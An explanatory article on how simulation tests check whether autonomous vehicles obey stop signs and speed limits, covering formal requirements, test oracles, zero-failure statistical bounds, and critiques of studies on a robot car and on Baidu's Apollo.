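# Testing by simulation whether autonomous vehicles obey traffic signs, and what the results prove

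## What a traffic-sign requirement is and how simulation checks it

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software steers, accelerates and brakes without a person at the controls. In most designs, the software has two parts. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, including its signs. The planner uses that description to choose the path and speed. A car can run a stop sign because perception missed the sign or because the planner chose the wrong speed for a sign included in the description.

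Developers look for such faults mostly in simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual car on a virtual road. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call simulation the main approach to validating these systems, particularly for situations that are dangerous and hard to reproduce on a real road. A simulated run costs little, and engineers can repeat it exactly. It is harder to say how much a run proves, even for a single stop sign.

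### From a stop-sign law to a testable requirement

"Stop at the stop sign" is nearly a complete instruction for a human driver, but a program can return pass or fail only if the requirement also specifies which lanes the sign governs, where the car must stop, what speed counts as stopped and when the car may go again.

New York law requires a driver at a stop sign to stop at the clearly marked stop line, unless a police officer directs the driver to proceed (New York State Senate, *Stop signs and yield signs*, 2014). If there is no line, the driver must stop before the near crosswalk, or, if there is no crosswalk either, at the point nearest the intersecting road that gives a view of approaching traffic. The New York State Senate's *Stop* (2014) defines stopping as "complete cessation from movement". Before going on, the driver must yield to any vehicle that has entered the intersection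 from the other road or is close enough to be an "immediate hazard" (New York State Senate, *Vehicle entering stop or yield intersection*, 2014). The British Highway Code similarly requires drivers to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) puts that rule into logical form.

Speed sensors rarely measure exactly zero for a stationary car, and "immediate hazard" has no unit, so somebody has to choose numbers for both. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did this for German law in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They divide the road into short lane segments and attach each sign and stop line to the segments it governs, so that a stop sign on a side street does not apply to traffic on the main road.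 In their experiments, a car is at the line when the line is less than 1.0 metre ahead. It is standing still when its measured speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero, and the halt must last 3.0 seconds.

The three researchers chose these values, and other choices would be defensible. New York's law sets no minimum duration for a stop, so a car that halts completely for one second has legally stopped there but fails the German rule at these settings.

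Requirements of this kind have two halves. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, describe the precondition as the context in which a driving rule applies, and the postcondition as the behaviour that the rule allows there. For the German stop sign, writing "ego vehicle" for the vehicle under test, as engineers do, the halves come out like this:

- Precondition: the ego vehicle crosses the stop line in a lane that a stop sign governs, and no working traffic light controls the junction.
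- Postcondition: at some earlier time the ego vehicle stood still for 3.0 seconds with the line in front of it and less than 1.0 metre away.

Maierhofer and colleagues write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and duration of events. A second requirement, for moving off, has the precondition that another vehicle with the right of way is on a conflicting path. The postcondition is that the ego vehicle either stays out of the intersection or crosses without endangering the other vehicle. They again replace the legal phrase, here about endangering, with measurements. The ego vehicle must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder within 15 metres. It must not be in the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will be there within the next second, and it must wait half a second after the other vehicle has left.

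Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll propose in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that exceptions go into the precondition. The traffic light above is one such exception. Maierhofer and colleagues leave out others by assuming that no police officer is directing traffic, that there are no pedestrians or cyclists, and that the view of the intersection is clear. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the car would obey an officer. The check also has a gap at junctions without a painted line. The ego vehicle has no line to cross there, so the precondition never becomes true unless whoever prepares the map adds a virtual line.

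An if-then requirement also holds whenever its "if" half is false, so a compliance rate can greatly overstate how often vehicles obey a rule when it applies. Maierhofer and colleagues applied the stop rule to recordings of real traffic at two German intersections and found that about 90% of vehicles adhered to it. But most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign, so they counted as compliant. If fewer than half passed it, the 10% that broke the rule were more than a fifth of the vehicles it applied to. Most of the violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

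### One test from start to verdict

A test begins as a description in ordinary language, which *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) calls a functional scenario. For example, the ego vehicle approaches a stop sign on a side road and is due to go straight across the main road, where another car is approaching from the left.

The next step is a logical scenario, which replaces the words with parameters and a range for each. The ego vehicle might start at 20 to 50 km/h, between 20 and 100 metres from the stop line, and the other car at 30 to 60 km/h, between 50 and 200 metres from the junction. (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "abstract" level between the sentence and the ranges, written in a formal language that specifies what must happen but not how.) Some combinations are unfair. A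 car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, so it would have to brake harder if it started 20 metres from the line. Li and colleagues accept a test case only if there is at least one safe way to drive through it.

Setting every parameter to a specific value gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 80 metres from the line at 40 km/h, and the other car starts 190 metres from the junction at 45 km/h. The other car will arrive after about 15 seconds, about two seconds after the ego vehicle would finish its three-second halt if it braked gently. Ten values for each of the four parameters would make 10,000 concrete scenarios, even without varying the weather or road layout. The choice of which scenarios to run determines coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests exercise.

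The run then proceeds in a loop. As Li and colleagues describe it, the simulator sends the driving software a description of its surroundings, the software computes its movement for a short fixed period, and the simulator updates the positions of all the vehicles and starts again. Saha and colleagues ran theirs at 20 steps per second, which makes 400 steps in a 20-second test. This is called closed-loop simulation because what the ego vehicle does at one step changes what it meets at the next. In open-loop testing, the software proposes a path but does not drive it, and the tester measures how far that path departs from the one an expert driver took. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrafficSignBench* that an open-loop test therefore cannot observe a traffic violation.

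A separate program, the oracle, decides whether the vehicle obeyed the sign. It often comes from a different source than the scenario does. For example, version 1.0 of OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing scenarios, has no way to specify pass or fail criteria. The developers of the open-source simulator CARLA therefore supply their own, including a check for running a stop sign, according to CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support*. For the German rule, the oracle finds the step in the run's record at which the ego vehicle crosses the line, then checks the earlier steps for a long enough standstill in the right place. Suppose the ego vehicle halts 0.6 metres short of the line, waits exactly three seconds and pulls out, reaching the other car's path half a second before that car does. It meets the halting requirement but violates the yielding requirement, which calls for a gap of at least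 one second.

Two other outcomes are easy to misread as passes. An ego vehicle that stops well before the line and never moves again has broken neither requirement, so Smirnova and colleagues give credit only if it also reaches its destination. A slow ego vehicle may arrive after the other car has gone, so the run never tests yielding. To catch such mismatches, Bartocci and colleagues use a monitor that compares each finished run with the intended scenario. Preconditions fail surprisingly often. When Saha and colleagues had a language model write scenarios for a rule about stop-sign intersections, it repeatedly produced other kinds of intersections, and most of those on CARLA's maps have traffic lights.

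### What is simulated and what is real

"Simulation" covers several kinds of test rig. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Eight of the nine described versions of the same progression, in which tests include more and more of the real vehicle.

| Rig | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; a model stands in for the driving function | Everything |
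| Software-in-the-loop | The production software, on an ordinary computer | The car's computer, sensors, vehicle and road |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The production software on the car's own computer | Most of the vehicle, and the road |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car | Other traffic and some or all of the surroundings |

For the last of these, *From Code to Road* (2026) distinguishes rigs in which the car drives on a physical road from rigs that hold it on a laboratory test bench.

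One of the experts told Song and colleagues that software simulation may suffice for some functional behaviour but cannot expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. Delays alone could determine whether a car passes a stop-sign test. At 40 km/h, a car travels 2.2 metres during a 0.2-second lag before the brakes respond. That is more than twice the one-metre window in the German rule, and the car has to brake harder to make up for it. Published research relies mostly on software simulation. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of work on how far simulated behaviour departs from real behaviour, the largest group of studies (91) used no hardware or did not specify any. Only 25 reported using computing hardware such as in-vehicle processors.

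The type of rig does not determine how the planner gets information about a sign. Some simulators generate camera images or other sensor data, and perception has to find the sign and read it. Others skip perception and give the planner a finished description. Smirnova and colleagues use the second method, giving the planner they trained each sign as a data item that states its type. This lets them run thousands of scenarios and attribute any failure to the planner rather than to perception. However, a pass shows only that the car stops when it has correct information about a stop sign. If the perception system misses one stop sign in fifty, the car will run roughly one in fifty, even if its planner obeys every sign reported to it. Using production hardware does not guarantee that perception is tested, since a tester can feed the same finished description to the car's own computer.

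### Verification, validation and proof

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its written requirement, and validate it by checking whether the requirement, and the system built to it, serve the real need.

A feature that Tesla released in October 2020 shows how much a test result can depend on which rule the oracle uses. The "rolling stop" function was part of "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", a driver-assistance system that left the human driver responsible. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the function took the car through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without halting if seven conditions held. Among other things, the driver had to have enabled the function, the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had to have a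 speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software was working as designed. An oracle written from Tesla's conditions would have passed these rolling stops, while one written from New York's definition of a stop would have failed them. Tesla reported no known collisions. After two meetings with the regulator, it decided to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles.

The oracle's thresholds also need validating. Tesla's rolling stop ranged from 0.1 to 5.6 mph. The top speed, about 2.5 metres per second, is about 25 times the tolerance that Maierhofer and colleagues allow. But the bottom speed, about 0.04 metres per second, is within the tolerance, so a car creeping towards the line at that speed for three seconds would count as standing still under the German rule.

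Li and colleagues use "verification" in a narrower sense, to mean proving that a property holds by reasoning about a model of the system. Such a proof covers every run that the model permits, whereas a test examines only one. If the property does not hold, the attempt to prove it may produce a counterexample, which is a run or sequence of events that violates the requirement. Testing can also find counterexamples, but failing to find any does not show that none exist. Li and colleagues consider proof virtually impossible for a complete driving system, because the system and its surroundings are too complex to model and the learned components, such as perception, are black boxes. Proofs about smaller parts, such as a planner's decision rules, remain possible, but they apply on the road only to the extent that the model matches the car.

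### The zero-failure bound

If the ego vehicle meets the stop-sign requirement in all *n* trials, the result rules out high failure rates but does not prove that the vehicle never fails. A short calculation gives the upper limit on the failure rate.

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle violates the requirement in a single trial. The probability that it gets through one trial is 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a perfect record becomes. The convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

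(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 trials without a failure, this gives 1 − 0.05^0.01, or 2.95%. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a car that runs one stop sign in 30, but not with one that runs one in 50. For larger *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 2.95%, fewer than one series of 100 trials in 20 would come out clean. It is not the probability that this particular car's failure rate is below the limit.

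Only trials that met the precondition count towards *n*. If the ego vehicle reached the stop line in 40 of 100 runs, *n* is 40 and the limit is 7.2%.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate in simulation. If a simulator always returns the same result for a concrete scenario, running that scenario 100 times counts as only one trial. Even 100 different scenarios on one map may share a feature that makes the test easier to pass, such as an unusually visible stop line, and they then provide less information than 100 independent trials would.

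It also assumes that the trials are a random draw from the conditions that matter. For a vehicle in service, those conditions are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself. Saha and colleagues ran their simulations on one map under a clear midday sky. That was reasonable for comparing ways of generating tests, but a failure rate from such runs would apply only to clear middays on that map. Menzel and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to record real driving, estimate how often each parameter value occurs and draw the concrete scenarios from that distribution. They object that recordings don't show which parts of the operational design domain the recording vehicles haven't encountered.

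Li and colleagues instead choose the most critical cases, arguing that success in those implies success in easier ones. If they are right, a clean record on hard cases is stronger evidence than the formula suggests, but this depends on their argument about how driving software behaves, and 3/*n* no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary traffic. With either choice of scenarios, the bound applies only to the failure rate inside the simulator. The rate on the road may differ because of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between the vehicle's behavior in simulation and in the matching real situation.

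## A robot car checked against 51 requirements

In *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System*, Kang, Mu and colleagues (2018) wrote 51 requirements for a small robot car that obeys traffic signs, and checked them with three kinds of software. They printed the formulas along with the results, so readers can see that in several places what the tools checked differs from the wording of the requirement.

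### The car and its requirements

The car is an Arduino-based robot with four wheels, four motors, a camera and a small lithium battery. It recognises eight signs: go straight, turn left, turn right, stop, maximum speed limits of 100 and 120, and minimum speed limits of 70 and 80. The camera sends images to a sign recogniser, which serves as the car's perception. A controller acts as the planner, choosing a manoeuvre from the sign type and the current speed, and another component calculates each wheel's speed. The car turns left by running its right wheels faster than its left ones.

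Requirements R1 to R36 cover the car's behaviour, R37 to R45 its battery use, and R46 to R51 the timing of its software components. These are typical of the behaviour requirements:

- R11: if the car is going straight at a constant speed and recognises a maximum limit of 100 or 120 that it is exceeding, it should slow down.
- R20 and R21: on recognising a left-turn sign, the car slows its left wheels if it is travelling at 70 m/s or more, and speeds up its right wheels if it is slower.
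- R35: a left turn takes between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds.
- R7: if the car is going straight at a constant speed and recognises a stop sign, it must start to brake.
- R34: after detecting a stop sign, the car must bring all four wheels to zero within 1.2 seconds.

The sign requirements depend on the car recognising the sign, so a car with a covered camera could drive past every stop sign without violating R7. The German stop rule depends instead on the lane that the sign governs. The robot's requirements also leave out the stop line, the length of the halt and the duty to yield, so a robot could meet all 51 even if it stopped ten metres past the line or in the middle of the junction.

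### Three checks, only one of which reads images

For ordinary simulation, the team modelled the car in Simulink, a program for building models from connected blocks. The camera block loads a video file and splits it into frames. The recogniser, adapted from an example for warning signs, extracts an outline from each frame using a colour channel that measures redness. It then compares the outline with stored templates and identifies the sign as the closest match.

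The team plotted the wheel speeds and used the curves to judge whether the car met the requirements. In one run, the car is travelling at 30 m/s when it recognises a minimum speed limit at 0.61 seconds and speeds up. At 2.2 seconds it recognises a maximum speed limit of 100 and slows down. Several signs later, at 7.1 seconds, it recognises a stop sign and brakes to a halt. Kang and colleagues count 14 requirements as validated by this run, but the evidence is thin because each one applied only once or a few times.

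Simulink Design Verifier searches for a failure across many possible runs instead of simulating one. The engineer writes the requirement as an assertion. For R7, the assertion is that if the car was at constant speed one time step ago and the sign type is "stop", the car is now braking. The tool then uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to look for a sequence of inputs that makes the assertion false. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the requirement for every input sequence the engineer has allowed. The team allowed the sign type to take any of its listed values at every time step, so the proofs cover a huge number of sign sequences. They don't test whether the car can recognize a sign in an image, because the sign type is supplied as an input.

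Statistical model checking is a compromise between testing and proof. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool of the same name that runs many simulations of a model containing random choices, records whether a property held in each one, and uses statistics to decide whether the property is probable enough. This takes far less time and memory than an exhaustive search, but it always leaves some chance of a wrong verdict.

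For this check, the team rebuilt the car as automata, which are diagrams of states and timed transitions. Signs appear at random, with a weight of 0.3 for "straight" and 0.1 for each of the other seven. Kang and colleagues also describe embedding code generated from the Simulink recogniser, but the random choice supplies the sign type, and none of its eight outcomes is a missed or misread sign. The statistical check therefore bypasses sign recognition, as the proof search does. Only the Simulink simulations run the recogniser, and the team reports no recognition error rate for them.

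Simulink Design Verifier found R1 to R25, R30 and R31 valid, although R16 passed only after a change. Many of these proofs took five to twelve minutes. The tool produced no result within the 50 minutes the team allowed for R32 to R36, which limit how long a manoeuvre may last. The team could not use it for the energy and component-timing requirements because the tool lacked the necessary blocks and did not support random elements.

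UPPAAL-SMC found most requirements valid, including R33 to R36, which each took a fraction of a second to check. It found R28 invalid. Both tools left R32 undecided, which gives the car at most 2.4 seconds to complete an acceleration. The team nevertheless calls R32 proved because the longest acceleration in the Simulink run described above took 1.59 seconds, but one run cannot prove the requirement.

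### A stop sign in the middle of a turn

R16 requires the car to slow down and stop if it detects a stop sign while turning left, with all four wheels decelerating to zero. Both tools found it invalid. The counterexample from Simulink Design Verifier goes like this:

1. At 3 seconds the sign type becomes "turn left", and the controller makes the right wheels run faster than the left ones.
2. At 4 seconds the sign type becomes "stop". The controller enters its stop mode and brakes the wheels on both sides at the same rate.
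3. At 5 seconds the left wheels have stopped, but the right wheels are still moving.

When both sides brake equally, the difference in their speeds stays the same until the slower side stops. If the right wheels are 8 m/s faster and every wheel slows at 8 m/s², the right side keeps moving for one second after the left side has stopped. A physical robot would probably swing to the left around the stopped left wheels.

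This is a real design fault, but testing the signs one at a time would not have revealed it, because the car responds correctly to a left-turn sign and to a stop sign when each appears alone. (A later section covers how many combinations of signs to test.) The fault is the study's best evidence for searching the model rather than watching a few runs.

Kang and colleagues responded by changing the requirement so that the car must finish the turn and then stop. They changed the model to match, and R16 became valid. They could have kept the original requirement and braked the faster wheels harder, but they do not discuss that option.

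The new R16 can conflict with R34, which allows only 1.2 seconds between detecting a stop sign and standing still. R35 allows a turn to last 1.5 seconds, so if the sign appears at the start of a long turn, the car cannot obey both R16 and R34. In one simulated run, the car began a left turn at 5.05 seconds and recognised a stop sign at 5.69. The turn took 0.91 seconds, so the car kept turning for about 0.27 seconds before it began to stop. That delay may be harmless, or it may take the car over the stop line, but no requirement mentions a line. The second verdict on R16 shows that the car obeys the new rule, but the study does not test whether the rule is a good one, which is a matter of validation.

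### What the 0.95 threshold guarantees

For most requirements, the team used UPPAAL-SMC to test whether the probability of a run without any violation is at least 0.95. Each run covered 3,000 time units, or 60 seconds of model time. The team reports its results at 95% confidence, a separate figure that limits how often the test may wrongly conclude that the car meets the 0.95 threshold.

By the method of the previous section, *n* clean runs are enough if a car that violated the requirement in 5% of runs would produce such a record less than 5% of the time:

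0.95ⁿ < 0.05.

For 58 runs the left side is 0.051, and for 59 it is 0.0485. So 59 failure-free runs suffice.

Fixing the number of runs in advance is what *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) calls a "single sampling plan". UPPAAL-SMC instead uses a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which decides after each run whether to continue. As Bulychev and colleagues explain, the user chooses one probability slightly above the threshold and one slightly below it, and the test stops when the results favour one of them strongly enough. With 0.96 and 0.94, and a 5% risk of error in each direction, an unbroken series of passes must satisfy

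*n* × ln(0.96 / 0.94) ≥ ln(0.95 / 0.05),

which takes 140 runs. If some runs fail, the test can take much longer, especially when the true probability is close to the threshold, as *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking* points out. Kang and colleagues list the time that each test took but not the number of runs, so 59 is a guide to the strength of the evidence, not a count of what they did.

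For R51, which limits the delay between the camera and the recognised sign, the tool instead estimated the probability of meeting the limit and returned a range of 0.9 to 1. According to *Confidence Intervals*, a page of UPPAAL's documentation, 30 successes in a row produce the same range. The range allows for one violation in every 11 runs, so it is not evidence of near-perfect timing.

Whether 95% is good enough depends heavily on the length of a run. A car that violates a requirement in one 60-second run out of 20 just meets the threshold. Over an hour, it would violate the requirement in about three of the 60 minutes, and its chance of having no violations would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

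The failure rate per sign is much lower than the rate per run, because each run contains many signs. R49 requires an image roughly every 700 milliseconds, or about 86 per run. If every image shows a new random sign, about 8.6 of them are stop signs. If the car also fails at each stop sign independently and with the same probability, a failure rate of 5% per run, or one in 20, corresponds to about 0.6% per stop sign, or one in 170. Many people would still not consider a driver safe who ran one stop sign in 170.

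The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for rarer situations, because UPPAAL-SMC counts a run as a success even if the requirement never came into force. Under the same assumption about images, two consecutive images have a one in 100 chance of showing a left-turn sign and then a stop sign. About four runs in ten would contain no such pair. Of 59 runs without a failure, only about 34 would test the car's response to a stop sign directly after a left-turn sign, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those runs would be 8.4% instead of 5%.

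Each run draws its signs afresh, so the runs are independent, as the calculation requires. The team chose weights that give the car a stop sign every seven seconds on average. That is a sensible way to look for faults, but it means the 5% applies to a stream of signs unlike that on any real road.

### Numbers that do not fit

It is unclear what unit the speeds are in. R20 defines high speed as at least 70 m/s (252 km/h), and the simulated car reaches 119 m/s (428 km/h), which no small robot with an 1,800 mAh battery could do. The limits on the signs have no unit, but the team compares them directly with speeds in metres per second.

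Speeds in kilometres per hour would suit the signs, and speeds in centimetres per second would suit the robot, but neither unit fits the rest of the model. Kang and colleagues give the acceleration as 8 m/s², but in one run the car's speed rises from 30 to 112 in 1.59 seconds. That is an acceleration of about 52 m/s² if the speeds are in metres per second, 14 m/s² if they are in kilometres per hour, and 0.5 m/s² if they are in centimetres per second. The energy limits also cast doubt on metres per second. R43 allows at most 400 joules for an acceleration, but even a one-kilogram car would gain about 5,800 joules of kinetic energy in going from 30 to 112 m/s.

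The car can stop within the 1.2 seconds R34 allows only from about 35 km/h or less, because braking at 8 m/s² removes 9.6 m/s in that time. From 70 m/s it would need 8.75 seconds and 306 metres. Even if the 70 means kilometres per hour, stopping takes 2.4 seconds, twice the limit.

In the Simulink run with the stop sign at 7.1 seconds, the car took 2.06 seconds to stop. Kang and colleagues write that this satisfies R34, but their own list of requirements sets the limit at 1.2 seconds. The discrepancy may arise because the formula they gave to Simulink Design Verifier appears to allow 2.4 seconds, the same as for R32 and R33. If the statistical check also used 2.4 seconds, its "valid" result does not show whether the car meets the 1.2-second limit.

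The team judged R46 and R48, like R34, against looser limits than the requirements set. R46 allows the recogniser 200 to 400 milliseconds, but the team accepted 200 to 600. R48 requires the controller's inputs to arrive within 40 milliseconds of one another, but the team accepted 400.

R29 refers to a maximum speed limit of 80, but the car recognises only 100 and 120 as maximum limits. The word "maximum" is probably a mistake for "minimum", because 80 is one of the car's two minimum limits and the formula for R29 uses the variable for minimum limits. The mistake matters because an engineer who followed the wording would build a car that stays below 80, while a car that drives at 90 or more does better under the formula.

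A more serious weakness is that the formula for R26 leaves out the runs in which the car breaks the speed limit. After a maximum-limit sign of 100, R26 requires the car to "maintain a *safe limit speed*". Under the team's formula, the car passes if it is at least as likely to stay at or below 90 as to stay between 90 and 100. A car that exceeded 100 in 97 runs out of 100, stayed at or below 90 in two, and stayed between 90 and 100 in one would therefore pass.

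Kang and colleagues cite one Simulink run as evidence that the car meets its speed-limit requirements. In that run, the car recognises a maximum limit of 100 at 3.4 seconds and is already below it. At 4 seconds it recognises a minimum limit of 80 and accelerates to 119. It slows down again only at 5.76 seconds, when another maximum-limit sign appears. On a real road, driving at 119 would normally be speeding unless the minimum-limit sign had cancelled the limit of 100, and the requirements contain no rule about that. R11 and R14 require the car to slow down when it recognises a maximum-limit sign, but they don't require it to remember the limit afterwards.

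R28, the requirement that UPPAAL-SMC found invalid, applies the same kind of comparison to the minimum limit of 70. The team identifies the cause of the R16 failure but does not explain the R28 result.

None of this affects the simplest proofs, those for R1 to R9, which require the car to start turning or braking when it recognises a particular sign and contain no speeds or time limits. The R16 counterexample also holds in any unit, because it needs only unequal wheel speeds and equal braking. The doubtful verdicts are those that depend on a number, including most of the ones about what a driver would call keeping to a speed limit or stopping in time.

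### Two follow-ups on timing

Members of the team published two further studies of a sign-reading car in 2018, both of which deal with 31 timing requirements. For example, the camera must take an image every 50 milliseconds, and the car must start to brake within 200 milliseconds of recognising a stop sign. The car now has 3 seconds to stop completely.

Kang and Huang (2018), in *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier*, found a way to add random behaviour and timing to the proof tool, which previously could not handle them. Six sign types appear with equal probability, and each simulation runs for 60,000 one-millisecond steps. All the requirements came out valid, although one check took more than eight hours.

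The threshold is again 95%, but Kang and Huang apply it to events within a run. A requirement holds if at least 95% of its events comply, whereas in the original study a single violation made the whole run a failure. They base this on "weakly hard" systems, which tolerate a limited number of missed deadlines because the consequences are negligible. That is reasonable for a camera that takes 1,200 images a minute, but harder to defend for stop signs, because a car that recognises 50 of them in a run can brake late for two and still pass. The braking deadline is also uncertain, because it is 200 milliseconds in the sentence about braking, 20 in the explanation of that sentence, and 500 in the formula that the tool checked.

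Kang, Mu and Huang (2018), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, checked nearly the same list with UPPAAL-SMC. Every requirement they tested against the 0.95 threshold passed. Whenever they asked for an estimate of the probability, the tool gave a range of 0.902 to 1. Thirty-six straight passes produce exactly this range, since a two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end and 0.025^(1/36) is 0.902. The tool therefore probably stopped each time after 36 clean runs, and the identical ranges do not show that the requirements are equally reliable. A check that the model could never get stuck did not finish because the computer ran out of memory.

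Some of these passes were almost inevitable. The controller may take 100 to 150 milliseconds, and the component that moves the car 50 to 100, so any model that keeps each part within its range also meets the combined requirement of 150 to 250 milliseconds. The longest simulated times were just inside the limits, at 29.8 milliseconds out of 30 for the camera and about 147 out of 150 for the controller, which suggests that the model draws each duration from the permitted range. If so, the result shows that the timing requirements are consistent with each other, but only measurements on the robot's own processor could show whether the software meets them.

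## Traffic laws written as formulas and tested on full driving software

Kang and colleagues checked models of a small robot car against their own requirements. Other researchers take the requirements from traffic law and test complete driving software built for road vehicles. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that generates scenarios to try to make the software break a law. Earlier tools mostly looked for collisions, so a car that ran every red light without hitting anything would have passed.

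### A formula that gives a margin

LawBreaker's formulas are in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a number, as in "speed ≤ 30". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" (written →) combine them, and further symbols specify when they must hold. G means at every moment of the drive, and F[0,3] means at least once in the next three seconds. With speeds in km/h, a 30 km/h limit and a stop sign could become:

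- G (speed ≤ 30)
- G (stop line within 2 m ahead → F[0,3] (speed ≤ 0.5))

The stop-sign formula is adapted from LawBreaker's formula for red lights. The precondition is to the left of the arrow and the postcondition is to the right. Saha and colleagues divide their specifications into the same two parts.

A formula can return a number as well as true or false. This number, the robustness, is positive if the car met the rule and negative if it violated it, and its size gives the margin. Take a car that slows for a stop sign and rolls through:

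| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 28 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 27 |
| Distance to stop line (m) | 16.5 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | past | past | past |

For the speed limit, the margin at each moment is 30 minus the speed, which gives 2, 8, 16, 24, 27, 21, 10 and 3. G takes the smallest of these, because a single moment over the limit breaks the rule. The robustness is +2, so the car stayed at least 2 km/h below the limit.

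The stop rule applies only at 3 and 4 seconds, when the line is less than two metres ahead. The margin is now 0.5 minus the speed, and F takes the largest value in the next three seconds, because one good moment is enough. From 3 seconds the values are −5.5, −2.5, −8.5 and −19.5, so the largest is −2.5. The window that starts at 4 seconds also gives −2.5. The robustness is therefore −2.5, meaning that the car's slowest speed was 2.5 km/h too fast to count as a stop. (Tesla's rolling-stop function would have allowed it.)

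The stop-sign score is less informative than the speed-limit score. A car that halts completely always gets +0.5, whether it braked early or nearly failed to brake. A car that halts just beyond the line also satisfies the formula, which only requires a low speed within three seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid that by checking that the car stopped before crossing the line.

### Run, score, alter, repeat

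LawBreaker first works out the different ways to break each law. A driver can break the rule "stop for a stop sign or a red light" at the sign or at the light, and the two failures may have different causes. The laws that Sun and colleagues tested have 82 such violations. The search then goes like this:

1. The tool creates 20 random scenarios, and the driving software drives through each of them in the simulator.
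2. For every violation not yet found, the tool computes how close each run came to it.
3. If a run commits a new violation, the tool saves the scenario and stops looking for that violation. Otherwise it keeps the scenario that came closest.
4. The tool combines and alters the scenarios it kept to make 20 new ones, and runs those.

The tool can change positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather, and the types of vehicles and pedestrians, but the only thing it sets for the ego vehicle is the starting point. The first round and the twenty after it total 420 drives.

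Suppose the car in the table stayed 2 km/h below the limit because a van was holding it up. If a slightly faster van reduces the margin to 1 km/h, the next round starts from that scenario. Testing with only pass and fail would not distinguish the two runs, because the car passes in both.

Companies may not be ready to use this kind of search. Industry practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a similar tool promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives that they cannot freely modify.

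### The violations found

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. They identified 60 relevant provisions of Chinese traffic law and could write 57 as formulas, but could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 traffic laws and Apollo 5.0 broke 12. In some runs the car rushed a yellow light and crashed. In others it hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red, or drove fast through heavy rain or fog. The team reran the cases at least three times to make sure they were reproducible. It also counted 173 test cases in which a violation and an accident occurred in the same run, which does not establish that one caused the other.

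No earlier tool of this kind existed, so the baseline was 420 randomly generated scenarios. Across three traffic situations and both Apollo versions, LawBreaker found between 3% and 25% more of the 82 violations than random generation. This modest gain suggests that many of Apollo's violations were easy to find.

The results provide little evidence about compliance with traffic signs. The 14 broken provisions concern traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking, speed in special conditions, and the use of signals and lights. Apollo did not break either clause of the article on ordinary speed limits. The team could not test some clauses, including the one that gives priority according to signs at an intersection.

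Apollo's perception was also still under development, so the simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles. LawBreaker evaluates its formulas on the same information Apollo receives, which avoids attributing simulator delays to Apollo. But, as with the robot car, driving past a stop sign that is missing from that information would not count as a violation.

*ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA against 81 formulas. It used a neural network, trained on 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated, to compose new scenarios in which several vehicles interact. Simulating a scenario took 87 seconds on average, so during training a second network estimated each scenario's score in about a hundredth of a second, with an average error of 7%.

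ROMAN also prioritizes dangerous violations. A language model rates each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for occurrence, and its weight is the product of the two ratings divided by 4.

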